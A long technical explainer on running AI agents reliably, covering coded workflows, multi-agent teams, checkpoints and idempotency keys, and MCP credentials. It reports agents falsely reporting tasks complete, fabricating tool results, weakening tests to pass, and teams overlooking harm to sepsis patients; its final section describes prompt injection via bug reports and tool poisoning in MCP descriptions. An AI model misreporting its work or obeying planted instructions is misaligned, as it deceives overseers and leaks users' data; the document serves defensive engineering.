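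The new code also shows how a fixed workflow can go wrong. Whenever the second agent fails, the program treats the customer as neutral and passes the message to the agent that handles neutral requests, so an angry customer would get a purely informative reply. The program marks such results as `degraded`, but this helps only if somebody checks the mark or the developer adds a step that acts on it.

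A workflow can limit its running time, the number of agents it uses and, approximately, its spending. A run that reaches a limit stops and keeps its results, so the user can raise the limit and resume. These features make long jobs easier to control. But dynamic workflows are still in public preview, and GitHub published no measurements showing that they succeed more often than `/fleet`.

Claude Code has a feature with the same name, in which the model usually writes the program. According to Anthropic, Claude writes a JavaScript script for the task, and a separate runtime executes it in the background. The user can read the script and run it again. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness. The model chooses the steps when it writes the script, and the program then determines which step runs next.

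A loop in code helps with long lists. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* (Tuggle and Chan, 2026) uses one to check a draft report to investors, with separate subagents to verify the claims and to challenge them. If the draft made eighty claims, a single agent might check sixty and report that it had finished, while the loop would go through all eighty. Newer models still carry this risk, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for turns that end before the work is done. The loop guarantees only that each check runs, and a subagent can still misread the source.

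Using a script also sacrifices some of the model's ability to adapt. If the fortieth file in a migration of 500 shows that the plan was wrong, a simple loop will still apply the same bad change to the other 460. A checkpoint after the first ten files would let a person or a model reconsider the plan, but only if the script's author included one.

### Rules around a model that stays in charge

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a less rigid kind of structure. XFlow is a system for writing workflows in a format that mixes prose with blocks of code. The prose tells an agent what to do, and the code states which values it may read and write, which steps may follow and what must be true first. Before any agent starts, a compiler checks the file for mistakes, such as a reference to a step that doesn't exist.

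When an agent produces a value, XFlow first records it as proposed. The value becomes validated once it passes checks of its form, and committed once it meets the workflow's conditions, which can include a person's approval. Later steps rely only on committed values. In the nightly run, a patch could stay proposed until a program had run the tests on it.

Li and colleagues wrapped XFlow around a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and ran it on τ³-bench, a set of customer service tasks with written policies. They recorded how often the agent completed the task, how often it obeyed the policies, and how often it did both. Each cell gives the result without XFlow and then with it.

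| Model and domain | Completed the task | Obeyed the policies | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 65.5% → 63.2% | 96.5% → 100% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 61.2% → 62.0% | 91.8% → 100% | 56.2% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 56.1% → 56.1% | 77.2% → 82.5% | 43.3% → 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retail | 87.6% → 85.8% | 95.6% → 99.1% | 83.7% → 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 81.6% → 85.7% | 87.8% → 93.9% | 71.6% → 80.4% |
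| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 99.1% → 100% | 63.7% → 100% | 63.1% → 100% |

XFlow changed how the agents worked much more than how often they finished their tasks. In one airline task, a customer wanted to correct a passenger's name. The agent without XFlow asked whether the date of birth was still right, took the customer's answer as permission and changed the booking. The agent with XFlow asked for explicit confirmation before making the change. Both agents reached the right result, so a test that checked only the final booking would have rated them the same.

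The compliance scores measure how well the models follow the benchmark's own policies. XFlow presumably enforces many of the same rules, so part of the gain shows only that enforcement works. The models are also fairly small, and a stronger one might break fewer rules without enforcement. But more capable models don't always comply better. On the telecom tasks, DeepSeek completed far more of the work than Qwen but broke the policies more often.

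XFlow helped less when the work itself was difficult. On CorpusQA, which asks questions about very long collections of text, it raised an existing retrieval system's score by 2.4 points with Qwen and 0.9 with DeepSeek. One of the gains came from an accounting rule, written as a single line of code in the workflow. Without it, the system had treated money that Texas Instruments received from its investments as money spent on them. On the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 77.4% to 79.8%, or 12 more bugs fixed, a difference that could be due to chance.

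These results are compatible with the LangGraph experiment. There, the orchestrator showed the model only one piece of the procedure at a time. XFlow left the agent in place and blocked certain actions until their conditions were met. A team can therefore show the model the full procedure and still use code to block steps attempted too early.

### When the next step belongs to another agent

With several agents, the orchestrator also decides which agent does each task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts token use at three to ten times that of a single agent on the same task, because agents need overlapping context and have to report to one another. A team of agents can also be less careful than any of its members would be alone.

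*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same work to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine Claude agents, in which a project manager divided the job among eight programmers. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% target, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each averages $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

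Teams of agents missed more patients than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone or from how the team did on a different task.

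Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. The programmers kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix it when an agent noticed that it was missing patients. Across the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. After statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

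This is good evidence for the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the adjustment rests on correlations. In addition, the behaviours were identified from the transcripts by another Claude model that knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task.

A workflow enforced in code can guarantee that a review happens and still let through the problem the review was supposed to catch. In some of the attempted remedies, the harness held each programmer's work until a reviewer had approved it. This did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

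Results improved most when the project manager both wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams' results back into the range of a single agent. On the news task, it did so for most models but only narrowed the gap for Opus 4.6. The lead restored the missing tests and repairs. The document barely affected testing but seems to have made each programmer more cautious. In a separate test with consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead took the same role, Opus 4.1 teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

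Srinivasan and colleagues did not try having the harness run the complete sepsis program after every change and reject any version that missed too many patients. Such a check would not depend on an agent taking responsibility, but the developer would have to decide beforehand how many missed patients were too many. The task left that choice to the agents.

### A thousand agents and one proof

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much of a team's work a model can direct when a program can check the results. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and in 2026 Anthropic had agents rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

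The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Columbia DAPLab (2026) reports that they also repeated one another's work. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent can find a piece that is ready to work on. Dozens of agents using the graph finished in 11 days. A researcher occasionally suggested priorities but, according to Anthropic's technical note, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

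*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment without Prove2Me, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers ran on an early version of that model. The lead divided the work, and the helpers claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. Each agent had its own sandbox and its own branch of the code, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the earlier experiment and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

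The agents no longer needed a platform designed for mathematics, at least for this problem. But they ran on a newer model and started with more than the first team had. Anthropic gave them the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, along with 47 smaller results from the earlier proof, and those milestones had already divided up much of the problem. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

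The model didn't control everything either. The agents chose how to prove the theorem, but Lean rejected faulty or incomplete proofs no matter how confident an agent was. The database's transactions kept simultaneous changes from corrupting the shared records. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue.

The clear hierarchy probably helped too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when they can treat one another like tools, making a definite request and getting a definite result. They have more trouble when they are long-lived equals with their own goals and nobody in charge.

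### Choosing for each part of the job

The LangGraph experiment applies best when a strong model follows a written procedure that fits in the prompt, in a conversation where the customer can correct mistakes. A team with such a job has little reason to start with a graph. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) similarly recommends starting a multi-agent system with the simplest arrangement that could work and watching where it struggles.

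The evidence for using code is strongest for steps that must happen every time and that a program can check, such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking or going through every item on a list. XFlow's small gains on tasks that depend on understanding a bug or a document suggest that code helps less there. The Fermat result applies to work that divides into many pieces that a computer can verify, and few jobs have a checker as strict as Lean. The sepsis team had training data to test against but no agreed standard for when the program was safe enough to release.

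The nightly run contains both kinds of step. The agent needs freedom while it looks for the cause of a failure, but the team can put the steps before and after that in code:

```python
before = set(run_tests(main))         # names of failing tests
if before:
    patch = agent("Fix one of these failures.", before)
    after = set(run_tests(main, patch))
    if changes_tests(patch):
        open_issue("The agent wants to change a test", patch)
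    elif after < before:              # fixed one, broke none
        open_pull_request(patch)
    else:
        open_issue("No fix tonight", patch)
```

The agent can read and edit whatever it needs in any order. The program then compares the test results from before and after the edits, and opens a pull request only if at least one failure has gone and no new one has appeared. The agent can't get a patch through by weakening a test. Sometimes, though, the billing code is right and the test needs to be fixed. The program can't determine whether a test change is correct, so it opens an issue and leaves the decision to an engineer.

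## Where the state of a run is kept, and what happens after a failure

The nightly program opens a pull request only if the test results improve. Its machine can fail at any line, and what the team can then recover depends on four kinds of state: the conversation, which contains everything the model has read and written; the files, including the edited billing code; the position in the task, which is the list of steps already done; and any changes the run made to outside systems, such as opening a pull request or posting a message.

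The team can copy the conversation, the files and the run's position to safe storage, but not a change made outside the run, which exists only on the code host or in the chat. The team can keep a record of that change, but the record may be missing or wrong.

| Approach | Conversation | Files | Position in the task | Record of outside changes | If the machine dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless MCP server | In the client's harness | In the server's storage, if a tool saves any | In handles and task IDs that the client holds | In the service behind the server | Another copy of the server takes the next request, but the interrupted call may or may not have taken effect |
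| SDK run | In the program's memory and any saved run state | In the sandbox and any snapshots | In any saved run state | In tool results within the conversation | Only what the program saved elsewhere survives |
| Hosted session | In the vendor's log | In a sandbox | In the vendor's log | In tool results within the log | The log survives, but unsaved files do not |
| CI job | On the runner | On the runner and in any artifacts | In the CI service's list of finished jobs | In the job's output | Finished jobs and their artifacts survive, but the interrupted job has to start again |
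| Durable engine | In the event history, or in storage it refers to | In a sandbox or other storage | In the event history | In the saved results of finished steps | Another worker continues from the last recorded step, but the files need their own copy |

A hosted session can still lose a task before work on it begins. OpenAI's *Session webhooks* warns that a new task waiting for the team's sandbox to connect is not held in a durable queue, so the team may have to send it again after a crash. The scheduler therefore needs its own copy of the task, and it should check the session before resending. An `idle` status doesn't show whether the task needs to be resent, because it means only that the session is ready for more input.

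### The cost of starting again

Suppose each step of a run succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure sends the run back to the beginning. Let *E*(*n*) be the average number of steps the run has to attempt before it completes *n* in a row. It first needs *E*(*n* − 1) attempts to complete *n* − 1 steps, and then it attempts one more. With probability 1 − *p* that step fails and everything starts over, so

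*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) *E*(*n*)

Rearranging gives *E*(*n*) = (*E*(*n* − 1) + 1)/*p*. Since *E*(0) = 0, *E*(*n*) is the sum of 1/*p*, 1/*p*² and so on up to 1/*pⁿ*, which is

*E*(*n*) = (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*)

If the run saves a checkpoint after every step, it repeats only the step that failed. Each step then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the whole run takes *n*/*p*. With *p* = 0.98, the averages are:

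| Steps in the run | No checkpoints | Checkpoint every 20 steps | Checkpoint after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 200 | 2,790 | 249 | 204 |

Checkpoints make little difference to the short run. Only 1.8% of attempts at the long one would get through all 200 steps without a failure, so a job attempted once a night would take 57 nights on average. A checkpoint every 20 steps removes most of the extra work. A team could therefore get most of the benefit in CI by splitting a long migration into ten jobs that each save their result.

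The formula assumes that every step uses the same amount of resources and is equally likely to fail, that the system detects failures at once, and that saving and restoring use no resources and always work. It also assumes that failures are independent, which is the least realistic assumption because every retry fails during an outage at the model provider.

Even with a checkpoint after every step, the 200-step run fails about four times on average. Any of those failures could happen during a step that changes something outside the run.

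### A pull request that nobody recorded

Suppose the nightly program opens pull request 482 on GitHub, but the machine crashes before the program saves that number. The last checkpoint shows that the patch is ready and the pull request still has to be opened, so the restarted run may open a second one.

Moving the checkpoint doesn't help, because GitHub and the team's storage are separate systems and the program can't update both in a single operation. If the program records the pull request before asking GitHub to create it, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a pull request that doesn't exist. Recording it afterwards means that a crash between the steps leaves a pull request without a record.

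GitHub prevents some duplicates by rejecting a second pull request from the same branch to the same target, as shown in a 2014 post on the Japanese site Qiita, *GitHub API v3 で既に Pull Request が存在するブランチを指定してもう一度 Pull Request を作ろうとするとどうなるのか*. But a restarted agent can easily create a duplicate by choosing a new branch name, such as `fix-rounding-error` the first time and `fix-invoice-total` the second. GitHub Agentic Workflows also adds a random suffix to branch names by default, so a rerun can produce a second pull request even if the agent chooses the same name.

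In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem with payments. Their agent made transfers through a simulated bank, which recognised duplicates by a reference that the agent generated. When they restored the agent to a checkpoint just before the transfer, it generated a new reference and the bank paid again. This happened in all ten trials, while ten trials without a checkpoint produced no duplicates. They placed the checkpoint where it would expose the problem, so the 100% rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But the trials show that a reference doesn't prevent duplicate payments if the model generates a new one after being restored. They also found reports of repeated or leftover side effects for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

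### Keys, checks and compensation

An idempotency key labels one intended action. The service carries out each key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. The key has to stay the same on every attempt, so the program should build it from facts that don't change, such as the date of the run. The nightly team can use the branch name as its key:

```python
def open_pull_request(run_date, patch):
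    branch = f"nightly/{run_date}"        # same on every attempt
    existing = find_pull_request(branch)  # open or closed
    if existing:
        return existing.number
    push(branch, patch)
    return create_pull_request(branch, "main").number
```

If pull request 482 exists, the function finds it and returns its number. If the first request is still on its way, the function finds nothing and opens a pull request. GitHub then rejects the delayed request because the branch already has a pull request. The team should test this behaviour, since the Qiita post warns that GitHub had not documented it. The team should also set `run_date` once, at the start of the run, so that a retry the next day uses the same name.

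Without a key, checking for a result before resending a request doesn't always prevent duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations that look identical to the agent. In both, a request times out and a check finds no result. If the network lost the request, the agent must resend it to finish the task. If the request is only delayed, resending it causes a duplicate when the original arrives. An agent that always finishes the task in the first situation will therefore create duplicates in the second if the delay is long enough.

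Li measured how often this happens with nine models and six simulated services, which kept a separate record of every action they carried out. Across 25,930 runs, Li introduced faults such as lost replies and delayed requests. The six strongest models produced these duplicates:

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded, but the service reported an error | 8% |
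| The request timed out and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models did well after a lost reply because they usually checked before trying again. In a comparison across four models, adding keys to every action that needed one cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without special instructions. The remaining duplicates came from runs where the agent left the key out at first or changed it on the retry.

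Waiting longer before checking works if the team knows the maximum delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait left duplicates in only 1% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait left duplicates in 16% of runs, while using keys with no wait left them in 8%.

Agents produced fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13% compared with about 30%) because they usually asked a human operator. The nightly agent may have nobody to ask at two in the morning. Its morning message isn't reliable either, because in 90% of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

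A compensating action reverses an earlier change. The team could close the second pull request, for example, but it can't undo a chat message that colleagues have already read. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, since the customer still paid twice for a while. Compensation also requires knowing which changes took effect.

Some systems reduce the need for it by holding changes back. *Cordon* (2026) collects a task's effects, releases or discards them together, and keeps the information needed to compensate for anything already released. GitHub Agentic Workflows does something similar when the agent only requests a pull request and a separate job opens it. If the agent's machine fails, nothing outside it has changed, but the job that opens the pull request can still fail partway through.

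A system can also avoid duplicates and still not know whether an interrupted action succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) built a system that records each action, sends a key with it and, after a crash, checks its outcome with the target service. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, it never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. With the check turned off, the system still made no duplicates but couldn't determine the outcome of any of 100 actions that a crash had interrupted. In the nightly run, such a system would open only one pull request but might never post the chat message, because it wouldn't know whether the pull request had been opened.

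Xu's full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. The tests used stored model responses, so this figure leaves out the time a model takes to answer. The slowdown would matter little for an agent that opens one pull request a night.

### Who has to supply the protection

When a client resends an MCP call, it gives the call a new request ID, so the server can't use that ID to recognise a repeat. The server's developer has to make it accept a key that identifies the action, or detect repeats some other way. Li notes that an MCP server can label a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint, and recommends a standard argument for keys. In tests where a service acted but its reply was lost, *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) recorded nine duplicates with weaker interfaces and none with interfaces that identified each effect.

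In an SDK run, the team's program should create the key, save it before the call and reuse it on every attempt. The team should also check whether its software retries failed calls automatically. In Li's tests, automatically retrying every timeout and server error reduced the share of runs without a mistake or duplicate from 72% to 50%. The choice of harness made little difference, as three commercial or open-source harnesses and a minimal one each produced duplicates in 26% to 30% of runs.

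With a hosted harness, either the team's program or the MCP server has to prevent repeated actions, depending on which one handles the call. If the team's program posts "Tests pass again" and crashes before returning the result, the same call will still be waiting when it restarts. To avoid posting the message twice, the program can use the call's turn ID and call ID from OpenAI as a key, if the chat service accepts one. Otherwise, it can check the channel for the message before posting. When the harness calls an MCP server directly, the team's program isn't involved, so the server has to prevent the duplicate.

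Anthropic's external log has the same gap as a checkpoint, because a tool call may have taken effect before its result reached the log.

In CI, the person who writes a GitHub Agentic Workflows workflow can set `preserve-branch-name: true` to remove the random suffix from the branch name, and can instruct the agent to put the date in the name. If that branch already exists, GitHub by default opens an issue instead of a second pull request, but this depends on the model using the right name. GitHub (2025) also added `skip-if-match`, which skips a run if a search finds a matching issue or pull request. The search can use the hidden marker that, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, identifies everything a workflow has created. The nightly team could skip new runs while an earlier pull request is still open, which would also reduce its reviewers' workload.

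A durable engine has an advantage over an ordinary checkpoint here. If the model call and the action are separate steps, a retry uses the saved arguments, including any key, so the model can't generate a new one. The developer still has to include a key, and the service has to honour it.

### Tool errors during a run

Tools often fail while the machine keeps running. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates faults that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, from those it can't, such as a suspended account. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) reports 1,350 tests with two open models and three kinds of agent software, including OpenAI's Agents SDK. Faults in MCP tools lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model lost about as much of its score as the smaller one. Many of the faults were permanent, so retrying would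 not have fixed them.

Telling an agent how to recover may not help. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents create issues and write reports on a real installation of GitLab, a code host, and introduced errors as they worked. When an agent tried to finish too early, Gupta gave it a list of unfinished steps and advice in some runs, and only another turn in others. Compared with another turn alone, the list and advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points, left GPT-4.1 mini's unchanged and raised GPT-4.1's by 1.1. A separate test of the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol found a drop of 7.9 points.

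GPT-4o mini did worse with advice in 20 matched cases, all involving a rate limit of one or five seconds. The agent stopped when it could have tried again, possibly because the advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. In an earlier test on the same kind of fault, one automatic retry raised full successes from 21 to 46 out of 48. Those errors occurred before the action took effect, so repeating it was safe.

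Better information seems more promising than general advice. In a later study, Gupta's revised system combined next-step advice with a record of which actions had actually run. It reached the correct result in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for agents that only got another turn.

### When the saved state contains a mistake

Restoring a checkpoint, like replay, also restores the agent's mistakes, such as the belief that the special rounding rule is a bug.

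Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that arose naturally when agents wrote programs to use simulated apps. In each case, the program had changed some data before it failed, and the agent then tried to continue. In 30 of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, the agent then did harm. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6%. In 20 of the 30, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the other ten, it deleted data or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product.

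An idempotency key can't stop a wrong order that the agent places only once. Trofimov and Novikov also found that a key built by software from the content of each call would have matched every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. In 30 of the confirmed cases, it would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied. Most of the cases came from one shopping app, and only 9 of the 200 they sampled used models from 2026, so current agents may do harm at a different rate.

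A tool that fails without an error message can also cause mistakes. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives a truncated result as an example, and reports that agents sometimes invent results even when they see an error. If the nightly agent reads a test log that ends before the failing test, it may conclude that everything passes. The study proposes basing recovery on what the tools returned instead of asking the agent to reflect. The nightly program goes further by rerunning the tests itself.

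For a short run, it may be better to discard the conversation after a failure. With *p* = 0.98, restarting a 20-step run adds only about five steps, and the model may interpret the rounding rule correctly on the new attempt. The program should still keep its branch name and its record of outside changes, or the new attempt may open a second pull request. Restarting a 200-step migration takes far more extra steps, so the team needs to keep several older checkpoints and be able to restore one from before the mistake. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo changes the agent has since made to outside systems, so someone has to find and correct them before the agent continues.

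## Who holds the credentials, and what an injected instruction can do

Checkpoints and idempotency keys protect a run from accidents, but not from deliberate attacks. Suppose a stranger files a bug report that includes an instruction for AI agents to copy private code into a public comment. If the nightly agent reads the report, it may copy the code. This is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows an instruction in material the agent reads. It works because the team's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model in the same prompt, and the model can't reliably tell them apart.

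An injected instruction can lead to data theft only if the agent reads text from people the team doesn't trust, has access to something private, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, but an agent that can change things may still do damage.

According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), most of the hidden text on GitHub that addresses AI agents comes from projects directing their own agents. A filter that removed all of it would therefore mostly block legitimate instructions. Teams also need to limit what a misled agent can do, which depends on where the credentials are.

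| Approach | Where the credentials are | Who grants permission | What limits a misled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote MCP server | In the client, as a token for that server | A user, usually in a browser | The token's permissions and the server's checks |
| Local MCP server | In the environment of the machine it runs on | Whoever configures the machine | A sandbox, if the team sets one up |
| SDK run | In the team's program, unless the team copies them into the sandbox | The developer | Approval rules and network limits |
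| Hosted harness | With the vendor for remote MCP servers, in the team's program for its own functions | The developer | Tool policies and a list of permitted hosts |
| CI job | In the job's token and the secret store | The author of the workflow file | The token's permissions, and any split between jobs |
| Durable engine | With the workers that run the activities | The developer | Checks in the code around each activity |

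Secrets also need care in a durable engine such as Temporal, which records each activity's arguments in its event history. If a developer passes a key as an argument, a copy stays there, so the activity should fetch the key itself.

### Delegated access through MCP

MCP uses OAuth, a common standard that lets one program use an account at another service without the account's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure. For the nightly agent's chat server, it would go like this:

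1. The client contacts the chat server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find its authorization server, which handles sign-ins. It should also list the scopes the client needs, which are permissions such as posting messages.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser. An engineer signs in and approves the request.
3. The browser returns a temporary code to the client. The client exchanges it for an access token, using a one-time secret to prove that it started the sign-in.
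4. The client sends the token with every request, and the chat server checks that the token was meant for it.

The token travels in an HTTP header, so the harness can keep it out of the model's prompt. Requiring each server to check that a token was issued for it limits the damage if one server is malicious, since other servers should reject the tokens sent to it. This works only if the authorization server supports tokens tied to one service. The Model Context Protocol also forbids a server from accepting a client's token for another service and passing it on.

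OAuth can establish whose access a request uses, but not whether that person wanted it. If text in a bug report causes the nightly agent to post private code in the chat, the request still carries a valid token. Narrow scopes help, because a token that only allows posting can't be used to read other channels. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with few scopes and adding more when the client needs them. But if the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises.

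Authorization is also optional in MCP. Local servers that use stdio should take their credentials from the environment instead. If the nightly agent's shell runs in the same environment, an injected instruction could make the agent read those credentials directly.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not meet the current rules. The first version of MCP did not require authentication. The project adopted OAuth in March 2025 and in June required servers to check that tokens were meant for them.

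When one client uses many authorization servers, an attacker who runs one of them could trick the client into sending it a code issued by another. The July 2026 version requires the client to record which authorization server it is using, called the issuer, before the user signs in, and to reject any response that names a different one. If an honest server doesn't include its name in the response, the client may have nothing to compare, so the protection can fail. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

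A client must also keep its registration credentials tied to the issuer that supplied them, so if the chat company moves to a new authorization server, the client has to register again. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these are established OAuth practices, which MCP now applies to agents.

### How well MCP servers are protected

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two internet search engines to find 7,973 live servers:

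| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had left out authentication by mistake. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw, and it was given an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

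They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself automatically.

Zhou and colleagues tested only OAuth servers that offered automatic registration, so their results don't show that every OAuth server has flaws. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably better protected. The study predates the July specification, which deprecates automatic registration. The study's nine catalogue entries confirm that some of the flaws were real, but not that the operators have fixed them.

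*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of those used fixed tokens or API keys, so fewer than 380 were open to everyone. More seriously, it found 687 tools that offered operating-system command execution without requiring any credential. An attacker who finds one of these tools can call it directly, without prompt injection.

### Misleading tool descriptions

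An MCP server's tool descriptions go into the model's prompt, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. For example, the description of a date-formatting tool could include an instruction to send the tool private files first. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The team using the server may never notice, because people often see only a tool's name while the model receives the whole description.

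*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes tests from MCPTox, a benchmark of more than 1,300 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. The 20 agent setups tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also follows planted ones well. A team therefore shouldn't count on a model upgrade to solve the problem.

Poisoned descriptions seem much less common than missing authentication. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found them in 5.5% of a random sample of 83 servers. With so few servers, the true share could be about 2% to 13%. The paper also cites Maloyan and Namiot, who ran 847 scenarios on five servers and found that integrations using MCP were 23% to 41% more susceptible to attack than those without it.

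A description can also change after the team has approved it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no way to pin a description to one version, unlike the new skills, which come with checksums. The team's client could compute its own checksum of the tool list and stop if the checksum changes. This would catch altered descriptions, but not changes to the code behind an unaltered description.

Pinning also works only if the software checks the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw shared by Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a plugin's repository replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without the user clicking anything.

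Another proposal, TRUSTDESC, generates each tool's description from its code instead of relying on what the developer wrote. That suits open-source servers, but the nightly team couldn't use it for the chat company's remote server without the source code.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a broader extension of MCP. A registry would verify the identity of agents, tools and servers, and both ends of a connection would have to prove who they are. Each call would include information about who delegated it and how risky it was. The system would log this information and check it against detailed access rules. This should make it harder to impersonate a trusted server, but a registered, honest code host could still return bug reports in which strangers had planted instructions. Somebody would also have to run the registry and decide whom to admit, which might slow the growth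 of an open standard. Hou and colleagues support the design with examples but don't measure how many attacks it stops.

### The dispute over the stateless revision

In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (September 2026), Kale argues that the July revision moves the work of enforcing security from the protocol to server developers and the machines where agents run. Kale's main example is the handle, such as a `basket_id`, which replaced hidden session state. Handles appear in the conversation, so an injected instruction might get the agent to reveal one. Kale calls a handle obtained this way "a valid credential".

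Under the official guidance, a server must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. The guidance recommends storing each handle with its owner's user ID, taken from the verified token. If an attacker sends the nightly agent's handle with a different token, the server should reject the request.

Kale is right about servers that skip this check or have no user accounts to check against. Agentic AI Foundation describes a reference server that generates its handles from 128 random bits, which makes them impractical to guess but doesn't help if one leaks.

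Backslash Security makes a similar criticism, but the evidence doesn't support its claim that the old session IDs were generally tied to the user and checked centrally. According to PolicyLayer, the November 2025 guidance already recommended that servers tie each session ID to a user and check both on every request, so developers were already responsible for this. Alexander reports that the session manager in MCP's official Python library didn't check whether the user sending a session ID had created the session. Another signed-in user with a leaked ID could take over the session.

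Alexander also cites a survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, in which 90% did not use session IDs in their own code and only 0.5% used them for authentication. By this count, few servers lost a protection they were using. But a language model classified the code, and public repositories may not represent the large commercial servers that most people use.

The maintainers accept that handles are more exposed than session IDs were, but they argue that checking the user was already necessary and that this need is now easier to see. They compare a handle to the address of a Google document, which people can share because Google still checks who may open it.

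Neither design stops a misled agent from misusing its own user's data. If the nightly agent follows an instruction to empty its own basket, both the token and the handle are valid.

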